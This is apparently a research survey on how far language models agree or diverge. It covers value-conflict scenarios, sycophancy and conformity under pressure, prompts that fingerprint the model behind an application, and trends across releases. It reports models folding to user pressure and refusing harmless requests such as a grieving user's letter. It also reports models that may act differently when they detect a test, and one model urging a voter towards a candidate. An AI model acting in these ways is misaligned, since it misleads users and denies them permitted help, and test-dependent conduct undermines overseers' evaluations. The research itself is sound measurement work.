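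Zhang and colleagues began with 3,307 values that earlier research had identified in Claude's conversations with users, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a model wrote a request that forces a trade-off between the two values, plus two variants in which the user strongly favours one of them. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 each wrote about a third of the requests. In one request, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. After removing refusals and incomplete requests, they had more than 410,000 scenarios, of which about 300,000 were distinct enough to draw different behaviour from a model.

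Twelve models answered them: five versions of Claude, five OpenAI models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus described seven ways of responding to each value, from extreme opposition (0) to extreme favour (6). An LLM judge then matched every response to the closest description. The disagreement score is:

disagreement = the larger of the two standard deviations across models, one for each value

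Zhang and colleagues counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which guarantees that at least two models' scores are three or more points apart. The standard deviation is exactly 1.5 if six models score 1 and six score 4, and 1.66 if eleven score 6 and one scores 0. High disagreement can therefore mean that the panel is evenly split or that one model differs from all the others.

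At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement points to flaws in a specification by checking the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole specification and labelled each response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. In the table below, a response fails if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row covers 1,000 scenarios.

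| Scenarios | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

All five models failed 4.6 times as often in the last row as in the random sample. Zhang and colleagues also compared the scenarios with the most and least disagreement among OpenAI models and found rates of 9.7% and 0.7%, a ratio of more than 13. The paper's claim that violations are 5 to 13 times as common where models disagree comes from these two comparisons.

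Zhang and colleagues argue that if five different responses all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault. Their examples support this. In some, a request might be dangerous or legitimate research, so refusing breaks the instruction to assume good intentions, while helping breaks the safety rules. But the link is probably weaker than the one they measured, because a confusing scenario is likely to make both the models and the judges uncertain, and an ambiguous verdict counts as a failure. The judges also agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.42). When one judge's flag was enough to count a response as a failure, the share of high-disagreement scenarios in which all five models failed rose from 9.7% to 49.4%.

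### Differences between developers

The high-disagreement scenarios also showed which values each developer's models tend to express. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. OpenAI's models favoured efficiency and professional excellence, while Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth and critical thinking. On other values, such as business effectiveness and social equity, models from the same developer didn't clearly group together.

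Zhang and colleagues also looked for outliers, responses that differed by at least four points from those of at least nine of the other eleven models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most. Grok 4 often complied with requests that most models declined, and told an undecided voter to vote for Kamala Harris. Claude 3.5 Sonnet more often refused requests that other models treated as harmless. It was one of three Claude models that declined to write a grieving user a letter in the voice of their late father.

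The mix of models affects these counts. Ten of the twelve models came from two developers, so a Claude model usually had four others from the same developer that might answer as it did, while Grok had none. This makes it more striking that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood out.

The scoring may also have exaggerated the differences between developers. The judge was given all twelve responses at once, each under its model's name, so what it had learned about those models in training could have influenced its scores. Hiding the names would have avoided this.

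### Prompts that identify a model

Some prompts separate models very well while revealing little about their values. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) tried to identify which model an application runs on by sending it a few questions. They looked for prompts that draw very different responses from different models but consistent responses from any one model, even if the application changes the instructions or sampling settings.

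A prompt distinguishes models best when responses differ a lot between models and little within each model. For example, responses to one prompt might differ by an average of 0.5 between models and 0.4 within a model, while responses to another differ by 0.3 between models and 0.05 within one. The second prompt identifies models more reliably, despite the smaller difference between them, because much less of that difference is noise.

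Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 promising prompts and used a greedy search, which makes the best available choice at each step, to find eight that worked well together. With those eight, they identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. Useful prompts included "Who created you?", harmful requests, questions such as "Is racism wrong?", and sentences that mixed several languages. Some prompts revealed little on their own but helped in combination because they separated models that the others didn't.

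As with the shuffled labels described earlier, being able to tell models apart doesn't mean they differ in ways that matter. Several models in the study wrongly claimed to be ChatGPT or another company's model. Such a claim helps identify a model but doesn't affect the advice it would give about money or health.

Prompts chosen for one comparison may also do poorly in another. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap's eight prompts to trace modified models back to the models they came from. The correct parent ranked first in only 5 of 22 cases, and in the top three in 11. This doesn't contradict the original result, because tracing a parent is a different task from recognising a known model, but it suggests that researchers should choose prompts again when the panel or the question changes.

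Language models can also learn to write the prompts. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained an "investigator" model to write prompts that draw a described behaviour out of a target model. Some training runs settled on the trivial strategy of telling the target to repeat the desired text. Li and colleagues therefore penalised strategies the investigator had already found, which led it to find others.

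Their method examines one target at a time. It could be adapted to find differences by rewarding prompts that elicit a behaviour in one model but not in another. The penalty for repetition would be just as important, since without it the search might return many versions of the same disagreement.

### How many disagreements are due to chance?

The more prompts a researcher tries, the more disagreements will appear by luck. Suppose two identical models each answer "yes" half the time to every prompt, and the researcher samples each model four times per prompt. The chance that one model answers "yes" all four times and the other "no" all four times is:

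2 × (1/2)⁴ × (1/2)⁴ = 2/256, or about 0.8%

The 2 is there because either model could be the one that says "yes". Among 1,000 prompts, about eight will show a complete split. Publishing only those eight would make two identical models look strikingly different.

The best protection is to test the selected prompts again with fresh samples. For example, a researcher could draw 20 new answers from each model and confirm a disagreement only if the gap is at least 50 percentage points in the original direction.

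| True rate of "yes" in the two models | Chance of a complete split in the search | Chance that the retest confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 70% and 30% | 5.8% | 31% |
| 90% and 10% | 43% | 99.9% |

If the models are identical, the chance that the retest confirms even one of the eight splits is less than 1%. The retest confirms almost all the large differences that the search finds, but the search misses more than half of all large differences. Taking more samples in the search would catch more of them.

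The retest also corrects the size of the gap. Every prompt the search selects shows a gap of 100 points, even if the true gap is only 40. Researchers should report the new gap for every prompt they retest, because reporting only the confirmed ones would exaggerate the differences again.

A second check is to compare each model with itself. The researcher divides a model's answers into two batches, treats them as two models, and applies the same search and scoring. If 1,000 prompts produce 30 complete splits between two models and about eight between batches from the same model, roughly 22 of the 30 probably reflect real differences. This comparison also detects noise from the judge, as long as the judge labels the batches separately.

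Zhang and colleagues scored one response from each model per scenario, so their disagreement scores mix lasting differences with random variation. If twelve identical models had scores that varied roughly normally around the same average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, at most about 1% of scenarios (some 3,000 of the 300,000) would pass the 1.5 cut-off. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, more than a third would pass. Noise is unlikely to explain most of the 70,000 cases, because the differences between developers are consistent, but repeated responses to a few thousand scenarios would give a much better estimate of its share.

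Researchers should also report how much searching each disagreement took. Twenty confirmed disagreements among 100 prompts suggest that two models differ often, whereas 20 among a million suggest that they rarely do. For a pool of existing prompts, the report should include the size of the pool, the number of prompts selected and the number that produced confirmed disagreements. For synthesised prompts, it should include the number of attempts, including failures, and the number of calls to the models. Giving every pair of models the same search budget makes the results comparable.

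### Why found disagreements don't measure everyday difference

One confirmed disagreement refutes the claim that two models behave identically. It gives almost no information about how often a user would notice a difference, because the search deliberately picked unusual prompts. Models disagreed strongly on 70,000 of the 300,000 scenarios (about 23%), but Zhang and colleagues wrote all 300,000 to create conflict.

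Suppose two models disagree on 25% of prompts that force a choice between values and on 2% of all others. If forced choices make up 1% of what users ask, the overall rate of disagreement is 0.01 × 25% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.2%. Reporting only the 25% figure would overstate the disagreement in ordinary use more than tenfold. Prompts chosen to provoke disagreement should therefore be scored separately from prompts sampled from ordinary use.

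A confirmed disagreement may also come from something other than the models' dispositions. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused some harmless biology questions that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, including a request for a plan for studying synthetic biology. They attribute this mainly to a separate safety classifier that Anthropic had deployed with Opus. Users see the difference, but it is little evidence that the two models themselves weigh the risks differently.

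Two models may still differ even if a search finds no disagreement between them. Suppose 1,000 prompts are drawn at random from a pool, each model answers each prompt four times, and no prompt produces a complete split, in which one model always answers "yes" and the other always answers "no". The share of the pool that would produce a complete split is then probably below 0.3% (the 95% upper limit). But this search detects only 43% of the prompts on which one model answers "yes" 90% of the time and the other 10%, so such prompts could still make up about 0.7% of the pool. The result also doesn't apply to kinds of prompt that the pool doesn't contain.

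## Does the agreement hold when models are pushed?

A researcher can search for disagreement by changing the question, or keep the same question and use a pressure prompt, which is a prompt or conversation that pushes a model away from its first answer. For example, two models may both warn a user against quitting work to day-trade, but if the user then begs for support, one may repeat the warning while the other apologises for it.

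### Agreement before and after a push

The simplest measure compares the models' similarity before and after the push. Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions and agree on 90 of them. A user then tells each model that every answer it gave was wrong. Model A never changes its answers. Model B reverses 40 of the 90 answers they agreed on and 5 of the 10 they disagreed on. They now agree on 90 − 40 + 5 = 55 questions.

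Pressure may not explain the whole drop, because models also change their answers when someone simply asks again. The researcher therefore needs a control, an unpressured repeat of the same question. If agreement after that repeat is 84%, then:

effect of pressure = agreement after the push − agreement after an unpressured repeat = 55% − 84% = −29 points

Ignoring the control would put the effect at −35 points. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when the user asserted something false. Partly trained models can be far less stable. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) placed a verdict in the model's earlier turn and then had the user say something neutral. An early version of OLMo-3 7B abandoned the verdict 46% of the time. *Anatomy of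 LLM Sycophancy* uses a particularly clean control, the same conversation with only the line of pressure deleted.

Similarity can also stay high for the wrong reason.

| What happens after the push | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Both models keep every answer | 90% | 90% |
| Both models reverse every answer | 90% | 90% |
| A keeps every answer and B reverses 45 | 90% | 55% |
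| The user pushes for "yes" every time, and both models give in | 90% | 100% |

Two models that both reverse all their answers when pushed still match, although neither has kept its position. If the user pushes both models towards the same answer, the pressure creates agreement. Researchers should therefore report how often each model changes its answers, and should push towards each option equally often.

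### One word of pressure

Adding a single word to a question can push models in opposite directions. The first version of Parikh's tag-question study covered 45 models and 20 decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh gave each model a neutral question about an option and a version ending in "right?", and did this for both options so that a preference for one would cancel out. The "right?" ending changed the rate of agreement by between −32 and +32 percentage points, depending on the model. As noted earlier, "maybe?" raised it in every model.

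Parikh later extended the study to 106 models. Llama 3.3 70B and Nemotron 3 Nano both said yes to 68% of the neutral questions. When the wording included "right?", Llama's rate fell to about 40% while Nemotron's rose to about 92%. With "maybe?", Llama's rate was about 82% and Nemotron's about 93%. The two models would have looked equally agreeable on the neutral questions alone.

Some of the increases under "right?" reflect a habit of answering "yes". When Parikh replaced yes and no with the letters A and B, Phi-4's increase shrank from 24 points to 6. The decreases were more robust, since 48 of the 49 models with a clear decrease still showed one.

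Newer models from several developers responded to "right?" in the same direction. The effect went from +4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 for Claude 3 Haiku to −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Parikh found this reversal in five of the six model families studied, all except DeepSeek. The shared reversal does not necessarily mean that developers are converging on models that resist users who seek approval.

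The newer models seem to share a response to particular wording, not a general independence from the user. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement fell by 28 points with the "right?" tag but rose by 48 with this statement. The reversal also depends on how the neutral question is worded. When it was "Should I go with Luna?", models of every generation resisted "right?", and release order didn't predict by how much.

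### Holding a position over four turns

Parikh's conduct study applies stronger pressure. Each scene has four user messages, which stay the same whatever the model replies. In one, a maths teacher insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and becomes contemptuous. In others, a user wants a doctor's note for a sick day they didn't take, or wants encouragement to quit work and day-trade. For each scene, Parikh wrote a position that the model should keep, and LLM judges labelled each conversation "held" or "folded".

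In an early analysis of 38 models, Parikh found that the oldest third folded 43% of the time and models released since mid-2025 folded 23%. This drop alone makes newer models look more alike. Two models that each fold independently in 43% of conversations will have the same outcome in 0.43² + 0.57² = 51% of them. At 23%, the figure is 65%. Agreement rises because both models fold less often, just as it rises on a capability benchmark when both models answer correctly more often.

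The way models held their position still differed by developer. These are results from the first three scenes in the full study of 60 models, by Parikh:

| Developer | Folded | Distinctive behaviour, with the panel average in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8% | Held and named the user's feelings in 77% of conversations (41%) |
| Google | 25% | Held and cited its own rules or nature as an AI in 37% (12%) |
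| OpenAI | 30% | Held and warned of consequences in only 16% (38%) |
| Meta | 38% | Folded and wrote the requested document in 29% (5%) |

Six of the 17 labels for manner differed reliably between developers. Parikh then wrote six new scenes and fixed the predictions before testing the models on them. Four of the six differences appeared again. Two models can therefore both refuse to write the doctor's note, while one offers sympathy and an alternative and the other cites its rules. A score based only on the outcome would count this as full agreement.

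Some of these differences existed before the user applied any pressure. In the doctor's note scene, 94% of the models that folded did so in their first reply. In the day-trading scene, every fold came in the third or fourth reply. Scoring each turn separately would show which models disagreed from the start and which moved apart under pressure.

The choice of scenes also makes models look less alike than they would in a random sample of conversations. Parikh kept six of eight candidate scenes because 11 trial models had split on them. In one scene, a nursing student wants to drop out in the last semester to run an Etsy shop. Models on the panel gave up their stated position, or "folded", in 83% of these conversations, usually by taking back a warning without endorsing the plan. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 folded both times. The term doesn't imply bad behaviour, and Parikh acknowledges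 that many readers would find such an apology reasonable.

### Agreement with a made-up majority

A group can also push a model. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people judged which of three lines matched another after actors all gave the same wrong answer. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) adapts these experiments to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

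Each model first filled the blank in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence, which revealed the words it preferred. It then chose between pairs of words, with two filler options added. It did this 100 times alone and 100 times after reading the answers of 1, 2, 5 or 10 invented participants, who had all picked the word it chose less often.

With ten participants, the share of answers that followed the group rose by 49 points on average when the group's word was another word the model often used. When the model had never used the word, the rise was 30 points for a word very close in meaning to its favourite, 24 for a somewhat similar word and 0 for a very different one. For words the models already used, the rise was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

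Two models that usually agree when asked alone can agree less often after both shift towards a group's answer. To describe a student's feeling on seeing trigonometry problems in an exam, GPT-6 Sol always chose "dread" over "anxiety" when asked alone, and GPT-6 Luna did so 87% of the time, so their answers would match at that same rate. After five participants had chosen "anxiety", Sol chose it 96% of the time and Luna 63%. Their answers would then match 0.96 × 0.63 + 0.04 × 0.37 = 62% of the time.

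The invented answers repeat a word several times, so the models may have been responding to the repetition rather than to a majority. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) separated the two effects in six small open models. The table shows how often models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Text before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
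| "The answer is B", six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect occurred even without a speaker. These models have at most 9 billion parameters, so the proportions may differ in frontier models. But Rajasekaran and Vasileiou didn't include a version without participants, and until someone tests one, their results are better evidence that suggested answers sway models than that majorities do.

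A model can be right to change its answer. When the repeated answer was correct and wasn't attributed to a speaker, the models Hu and Qu tested corrected 63.1% of their mistakes. On factual questions, a battery should therefore push models towards right answers as well as wrong ones. Otherwise, a model that never changes its answer would look identical to one that changes it only when the user is right.

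### Which questions and pushes separate models?

Whether the agreement holds depends heavily on the kind of question. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested one model from each of eight developers on 200 items, with reasoning switched off. After the first answer, the user pushed a position in three increasingly direct messages.

| Kind of question | Average rate of giving in | Range across models |
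|---|---|---|
| Easily checked facts | 1.3% | near zero for every model |
| Quantities nobody could know | 8.0% | 0% to 35.6% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% | 0.4% (Grok 4.3) to 51.4% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) |
| Personal choices | 77.0% | 38.6% (Grok 4.3) to 99.5% (Gemini 3 Flash) |

When pushed, models still agree almost perfectly on simple facts, but they diverge on policy and personal decisions, where there is no answer to check. A battery that applied pressure only to simple facts would therefore overstate how well agreement holds.

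Differences in ability can also look like differences in character. On the hardest logic puzzles, models gave in during 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve, but only 3.5% of those about puzzles they solved reliably. Two models might therefore diverge under pressure only because one can work out the answer and the other can't. Comparing them on questions both can solve would remove most of this effect.

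Models can rank differently depending on how they are pushed. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* tested 11 models on short moral scenarios. In some runs the user stated the opposite opinion, and in others the user challenged the answer without offering one. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changing its verdict by 38 points over the control, while a hedged challenge raised it by only 5. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 3 and 15.

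Wording matters within one kind of push too. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, replacing the standard pressure script with 12 alternatives lowered the average rate at which three small models gave way by 13 to 29 points. Evidence on emotional appeals is mixed. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* found that Llama was most vulnerable to them and that repeated challenges had the least effect on all three of its models. In the study by Yang and colleagues, plain repetition worked slightly better than repetition with an emotional appeal. The designs may explain the difference, because Yang and colleagues used repetition in every conversation and tested the appeal only as an addition to it. A battery needs several kinds of push, each in several wordings, before it can support a general claim about agreement under pressure.

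### Would the models behave the same outside a test?

Models that recognise a test may agree in it but differ in ordinary use, so their agreement may reflect a shared response to being tested. Suppose two models choose independently, and each refuses a dubious request 95% of the time in a test. They will match in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases. If one refuses 90% of the time in ordinary use and the other 50%, they will match in only half of cases.

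*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model might behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Parikh acknowledges that the forced yes-or-no answer in the tag-question study could itself be a clue that the model is being tested.

How often models appear to detect tests depends on how researchers measure detection. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues for the claim that models can often tell when they are being tested. Models mention this unprompted less often. *SayDo* (2026) examined models that control robots, using episodes with a hazardous task and visible reasoning. In their reasoning, the models mentioned a possible test in 19% of episodes with a single reply and 6% of those in which the model acted, saw the result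 and acted again. Most mentions came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Such counts miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obvious hazard could both arouse suspicion and make the safe choice easier. *SayDo* reports that recognising a test had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model identified a test in its reasoning and considered refusing, but concluded that it was probably expected to do the task and went ahead.

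Experiments that alter a model's awareness of being evaluated are more informative. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises two of them. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that changing awareness shifted safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the shift varied between models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that adding or removing written statements of awareness had at most small effects on open-weight reasoning models. The difference in direction is the greater concern for a convergence study because it could change how similar the models look, as well as how safe they look.

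More realistic scenarios reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated deployments with handcrafted tests of GPT-5.2. On all three measures of test recognition, the rate in simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use, much closer than in the handcrafted tests. The remaining difference could still cause some distortion.

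It also helps to know what made the model suspect a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) collected transcripts of staff using Claude Code for real work and separated suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If a high-stakes request would also look suspicious in real use, the test may still represent that use. If the model becomes suspicious because the files look fake, researchers should make them more realistic.

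Another check is to write each item in a test-like and a use-like version. The test-like version could be a bare, numbered question, while the use-like version puts the same decision in an ordinary conversation with a plausible reason for asking. Both should have the same facts, reply format and scoring. If two models agree on 90% of the test-like items but only 65% of the use-like ones, the drop might come from the rewording alone, so the researcher needs a second use-like version as a control. If agreement on that version is 67%, ordinary rewording is unlikely to explain the drop. The researcher can also use a separate detector model to check that the use-like versions look less like tests.

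### Does pressure reveal character or only robustness?

Many of the differences between models appear under mild pressure. Yang and colleagues found that in 84% of the cases where a model ended up giving in, it began to do so right after the first push, which was typically no stronger than "I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X". Extreme prompts, such as one that lists ten invented participants, may show how much pressure a model can withstand rather than how it normally behaves. This concern applies less to prompts such as "right?" or a repeated request.

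However, these are still scripted conversations, and nobody has shown that they match how often or how hard real users push. As with disagreement-seeking prompts, scores for pressured items should stay separate from scores for ordinary use. Researchers can also increase the pressure in steps and publish the agreement at each one, as in this invented example:

| Pressure | Agreement, first pair of models | Agreement, second pair of models |
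|---|---|---|
| Unpressured repeat | 88% | 88% |
| Mild doubt | 86% | 62% |
| An opposing opinion | 83% | 58% |
| Repeated insistence | 55% | 55% |

Both pairs of models start and finish at the same level of agreement. But the models in the second pair would give different advice to any user who expressed a little doubt, while those in the first would do so mainly for users who kept insisting. Attempts to defeat a model's safeguards go well beyond these steps. They measure how well its protections resist attack, so they belong in separate security tests.

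## How can a trend across model releases be established?

A claim about a trend needs answers from older and current models to the same items, because new items could change agreement by themselves. If today's models agree on 80% of a battery's items, that is convergence if the models of three years ago agreed on 60%, but divergence if they agreed on 90%.

Measuring a trend also requires each model's release date. Several studies covered earlier, including those by Mazeika and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues, found more similarity among more capable models. But capability is a poor substitute for age, since a small model released this year may be weaker than a flagship from two years ago. Models also need to be compared within the same tier, such as small or flagship. If the earlier models in a panel are mostly small and the later ones mostly flagships, a difference between tiers will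 look like a change over time. In the One-Word Census, more than half of the correlation with release order disappeared when Parikh compared models within tiers.

Finally, a researcher has to separate a change in one model from a change in the others. Suppose that model A's average agreement with the rest of the panel rises from 50% in 2024 to 65% in 2026. Comparing each version of A with both versions of the panel shows where the rise came from:

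| | Other models, 2024 | Other models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, 2024 | 50% | 52% |
| Model A, 2026 | 63% | 65% |

Replacing only A adds 13 points, while replacing only the other models adds 2. So A has moved towards the others much more than they have moved towards A. Saved responses make this comparison possible even after a developer withdraws the old models.

### A map of 32 models

*Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* gives one set of items to models with a wide range of release dates. The panel has 32 models from six families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral), the oldest from 2019 and the newest from early 2026. Each model answered 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks once. The prompts include general-knowledge questions, mathematics problems, reading comprehension and short programming tasks. An encoder turned each response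 into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and the distance between two models is:

distance = (1 ÷ N) × sum over all prompts i of ‖E_A(i) − E_B(i)‖

Here E_A(i) is the embedding of model A's response to prompt i, the double bars stand for the straight-line distance between the two embeddings, and N is 10,000. If there were only two prompts and the responses were 5 apart on one and 1 apart on the other, the models would be 3 apart.

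The closest pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, were 6.8 apart. GPT-2, from 2019, was on average 88.5 away from the other models. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour came from the same family, compared with about five expected if neighbours were random.

Newer models were closer to models from other families, with a correlation of −0.52 between distance and release date. The encoder used to measure distance came from the Qwen line, which could have favoured the five Qwen models in the panel. But three encoders from companies with no model in the panel gave similar correlations, from −0.52 to −0.55. Distance also fell with release date when the comparison used individual tokens instead of whole responses, and when it used only the pattern of distances among each model's own responses.

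### What else could produce the decline?

None of those checks removes GPT-2, which came out almost four years before the next model in the panel. By the dates listed in the paper, GPT-2 alone accounts for about 69% of the variance in release dates. Suppose the other 31 models had an average distance of 40, with a standard deviation of 10 and no trend. Adding GPT-2 at 88.5 would create a correlation of about −0.55. The other models may have moved closer together, but the published correlation can't show this. Changing the encoder doesn't help, because all four encoders placed GPT-2 far from the rest. Recalculating the trend without GPT-2 would help and requires no new responses.

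Responses may also have become more alike because newer models are right more often, since most of the prompts have a right answer. A researcher could use the benchmarks' published answer keys to check whether distance also fell on the questions that both models got wrong.

Longer responses could have a similar effect, because the encoder averages the vectors of all tokens in a response, and an average over many tokens varies less than an average over a few. If newer models write more, their embeddings may move closer together for this reason alone. The token-level check can't rule this out, because its formula also tends to overstate the distance between short responses. Comparing only pairs of responses with similar lengths would be a better test.

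The map also compares each model with models of every date, and 22 of the 32 are from 2025 or later. This can create a decline in average distance even if rivals released at the same time stay equally far apart. Suppose that models released in the same year are always 10 apart, and each year between releases adds 5 to the distance. The other families have one model from 2023, one from 2025 and three from 2026. A 2023 model would be 21 from them on average, and a 2026 model would be 14. The 2026 model looks more conformist only because more of the panel was released in its own year.

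There are also two smaller problems. Fourteen of the release dates are approximate, which affects where those models sit on the time axis but not the distances between models. Model tiers also change within two families, with the GPT line moving from two "mini" models to the full GPT-5.2 and the Llama line from an 8-billion-parameter model to much larger ones. Overall, the map is good evidence that families have a recognisable way of answering, but much weaker evidence that rival developers' models have converged since 2024.

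### Creative prompts over three years

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) avoid several of these problems. They tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, and compared each model only with other providers' models from the same period. Their prompts were the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and ten items from the Alternative Uses creativity test. Because these prompts have no single right answer, rising accuracy is a less likely explanation for any increase in similarity.

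The models came out in 27 different months, which Patel and colleagues grouped into nine periods of three release months each. For every pair of models within a period, they averaged the cosine distance between the two models' responses over all the prompts. They then fitted a line:

average distance = starting level + slope × period number

On Alternative Uses, the slope was −0.01385 per period, and the distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the open-ended requests, the slope was −0.00167, and the distance fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Most of that decline occurred from 2025 onwards.

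Some providers release many more models than others. To stop them from dominating the result, Patel and colleagues randomly chose one model per provider in each period, fitted the line, and repeated this 1,000 times. The slope was negative every time for both sets of prompts, so the result doesn't depend on which model represents a provider. However, the 1,000 repetitions are not independent, because a provider with only one model in a period supplies the same model every time. The earliest periods have the fewest models and the most influence on the line, so a few old models could still account for much of the slope.

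Response length could also affect the result, because Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text, and two long lists are likely to overlap more than two short ones. They suggest limiting response length as a check in future work. The periods also differ in duration, so the slope isn't a rate per year. The decline on Alternative Uses is large enough to take seriously, but the decline on everyday requests is small and could more easily result from a change in style or length.

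### Newer models make more varied claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) found a trend that seems to go the other way. They studied epistemic diversity, meaning how many different claims about the world a model makes. They gave 27 models 200 prompts, such as requests for an essay, on each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. A language model split the responses into about 70 million single claims, and a program then grouped claims that implied each other.

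For each model and topic, Wright and colleagues calculated:

diversity = exp(−sum over all groups of p × ln p)

where p is the share of claims that belong to a group. If a model makes four claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If one claim makes up 70% of the total and the other three 10% each, it is about 2.6, because the model mostly repeats itself. Wright and colleagues also adjusted the sample sizes so that each sample captured a similar proportion of what the model would say, since a small sample misses more of a varied model's claims.

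One study compared models of roughly the same size within each family. Matching by size was important because larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Diversity rose over successive releases in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, but not in Qwen. GPT-5 had more than five times the diversity of GPT-4o, but its score of 2,621 was still below the 3,110 for the top 40 web pages from a Google search.

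An automated check found that about 14% of the claims left ungrouped belonged in an existing group, and each such error makes a model look more varied than it is. If newer models phrase the same facts in more ways, these errors could account for part of the rise. They seem unlikely to explain a fivefold difference, but a model that writes in more detail will also make more distinct claims.

### How can all these results be true?

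The studies in the table compare different things. One of them, the release comparison by Qiu and colleagues described earlier, used one model per family for each year.

| Study | Responses compared | Measure | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* | Different families, all dates, benchmark questions | Embedding distance | More alike |
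| Patel and colleagues | Different providers, same period, creative prompts | Embedding distance | More alike |
| Qiu and colleagues, between models | Different families, same year, open-ended prompts | 25 measures | More alike on embeddings, less alike on most other measures that changed |
| Qiu and colleagues, within a model | Repeated answers to one prompt | 25 measures | More repetitive |
| Wright and colleagues | One model's answers to 200 prompts on a topic | Distinct claims | More varied in most families |

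Models can each become more varied while also becoming more alike. Suppose old model A makes only claims 1 and 2 about a topic, and old model B makes only claims 3 and 4. Their successors both choose evenly among claims 1 to 10. Each model's diversity has risen from 2 claims to 10, but the old models had no claims in common and the new ones share all 10. Wright and colleagues would report more diversity, while a study that compared the two models' claims would report convergence.

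The findings within a single model are harder to reconcile, because Qiu and colleagues found more repetition and Wright and colleagues found more variety. Much of this difference is probably due to the prompts. Qiu and colleagues repeated the same prompt, while Wright and colleagues used 200 different prompts per topic. A newer model could be more repetitive on each prompt but more varied across prompts. For example, it might write nearly the same essay on democracy in every run, but a quite different speech on democracy when asked for one.

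The choice of measure also affects the result, because embeddings can miss contradictions and other differences in detail. When Wright and colleagues used embeddings to measure the responses they had collected, most of the rise in diversity disappeared, and only Gemma 1 and GPT-5 stood out clearly from the general level. The map and the study by Patel and colleagues both rely on embeddings, so they are better evidence that responses are converging in general subject matter than in specific content.

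### Related models are not separate evidence

Adding models from one family can create a large false trend. Suppose an early panel has one model from each of three families. Family A's model agrees with B's on 60% of items and with C's on 60%, while B's and C's agree on 30%, so the average across pairs is 50%. In the later panel, agreement between families is unchanged, but family A has five more models. All six A models agree with one another on 90% of items, and each agrees with B's and C's models on 60%. The average across pairs rises to 75%, although no family has moved closer to any other.

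| How the researcher averages the pairs | Earlier panel | Later panel |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of models | 50% | 75% |
| Only pairs from different families | 50% | 58% |
| Each pair of families counts once | 50% | 50% |

Dropping pairs from the same family removes most of the false trend. The remaining 8 points arise because twelve of the thirteen cross-family pairs now involve family A, which is closer to the other families than they are to each other. Giving each pair of families equal weight removes these points too. Patel and colleagues resample for a similar purpose.

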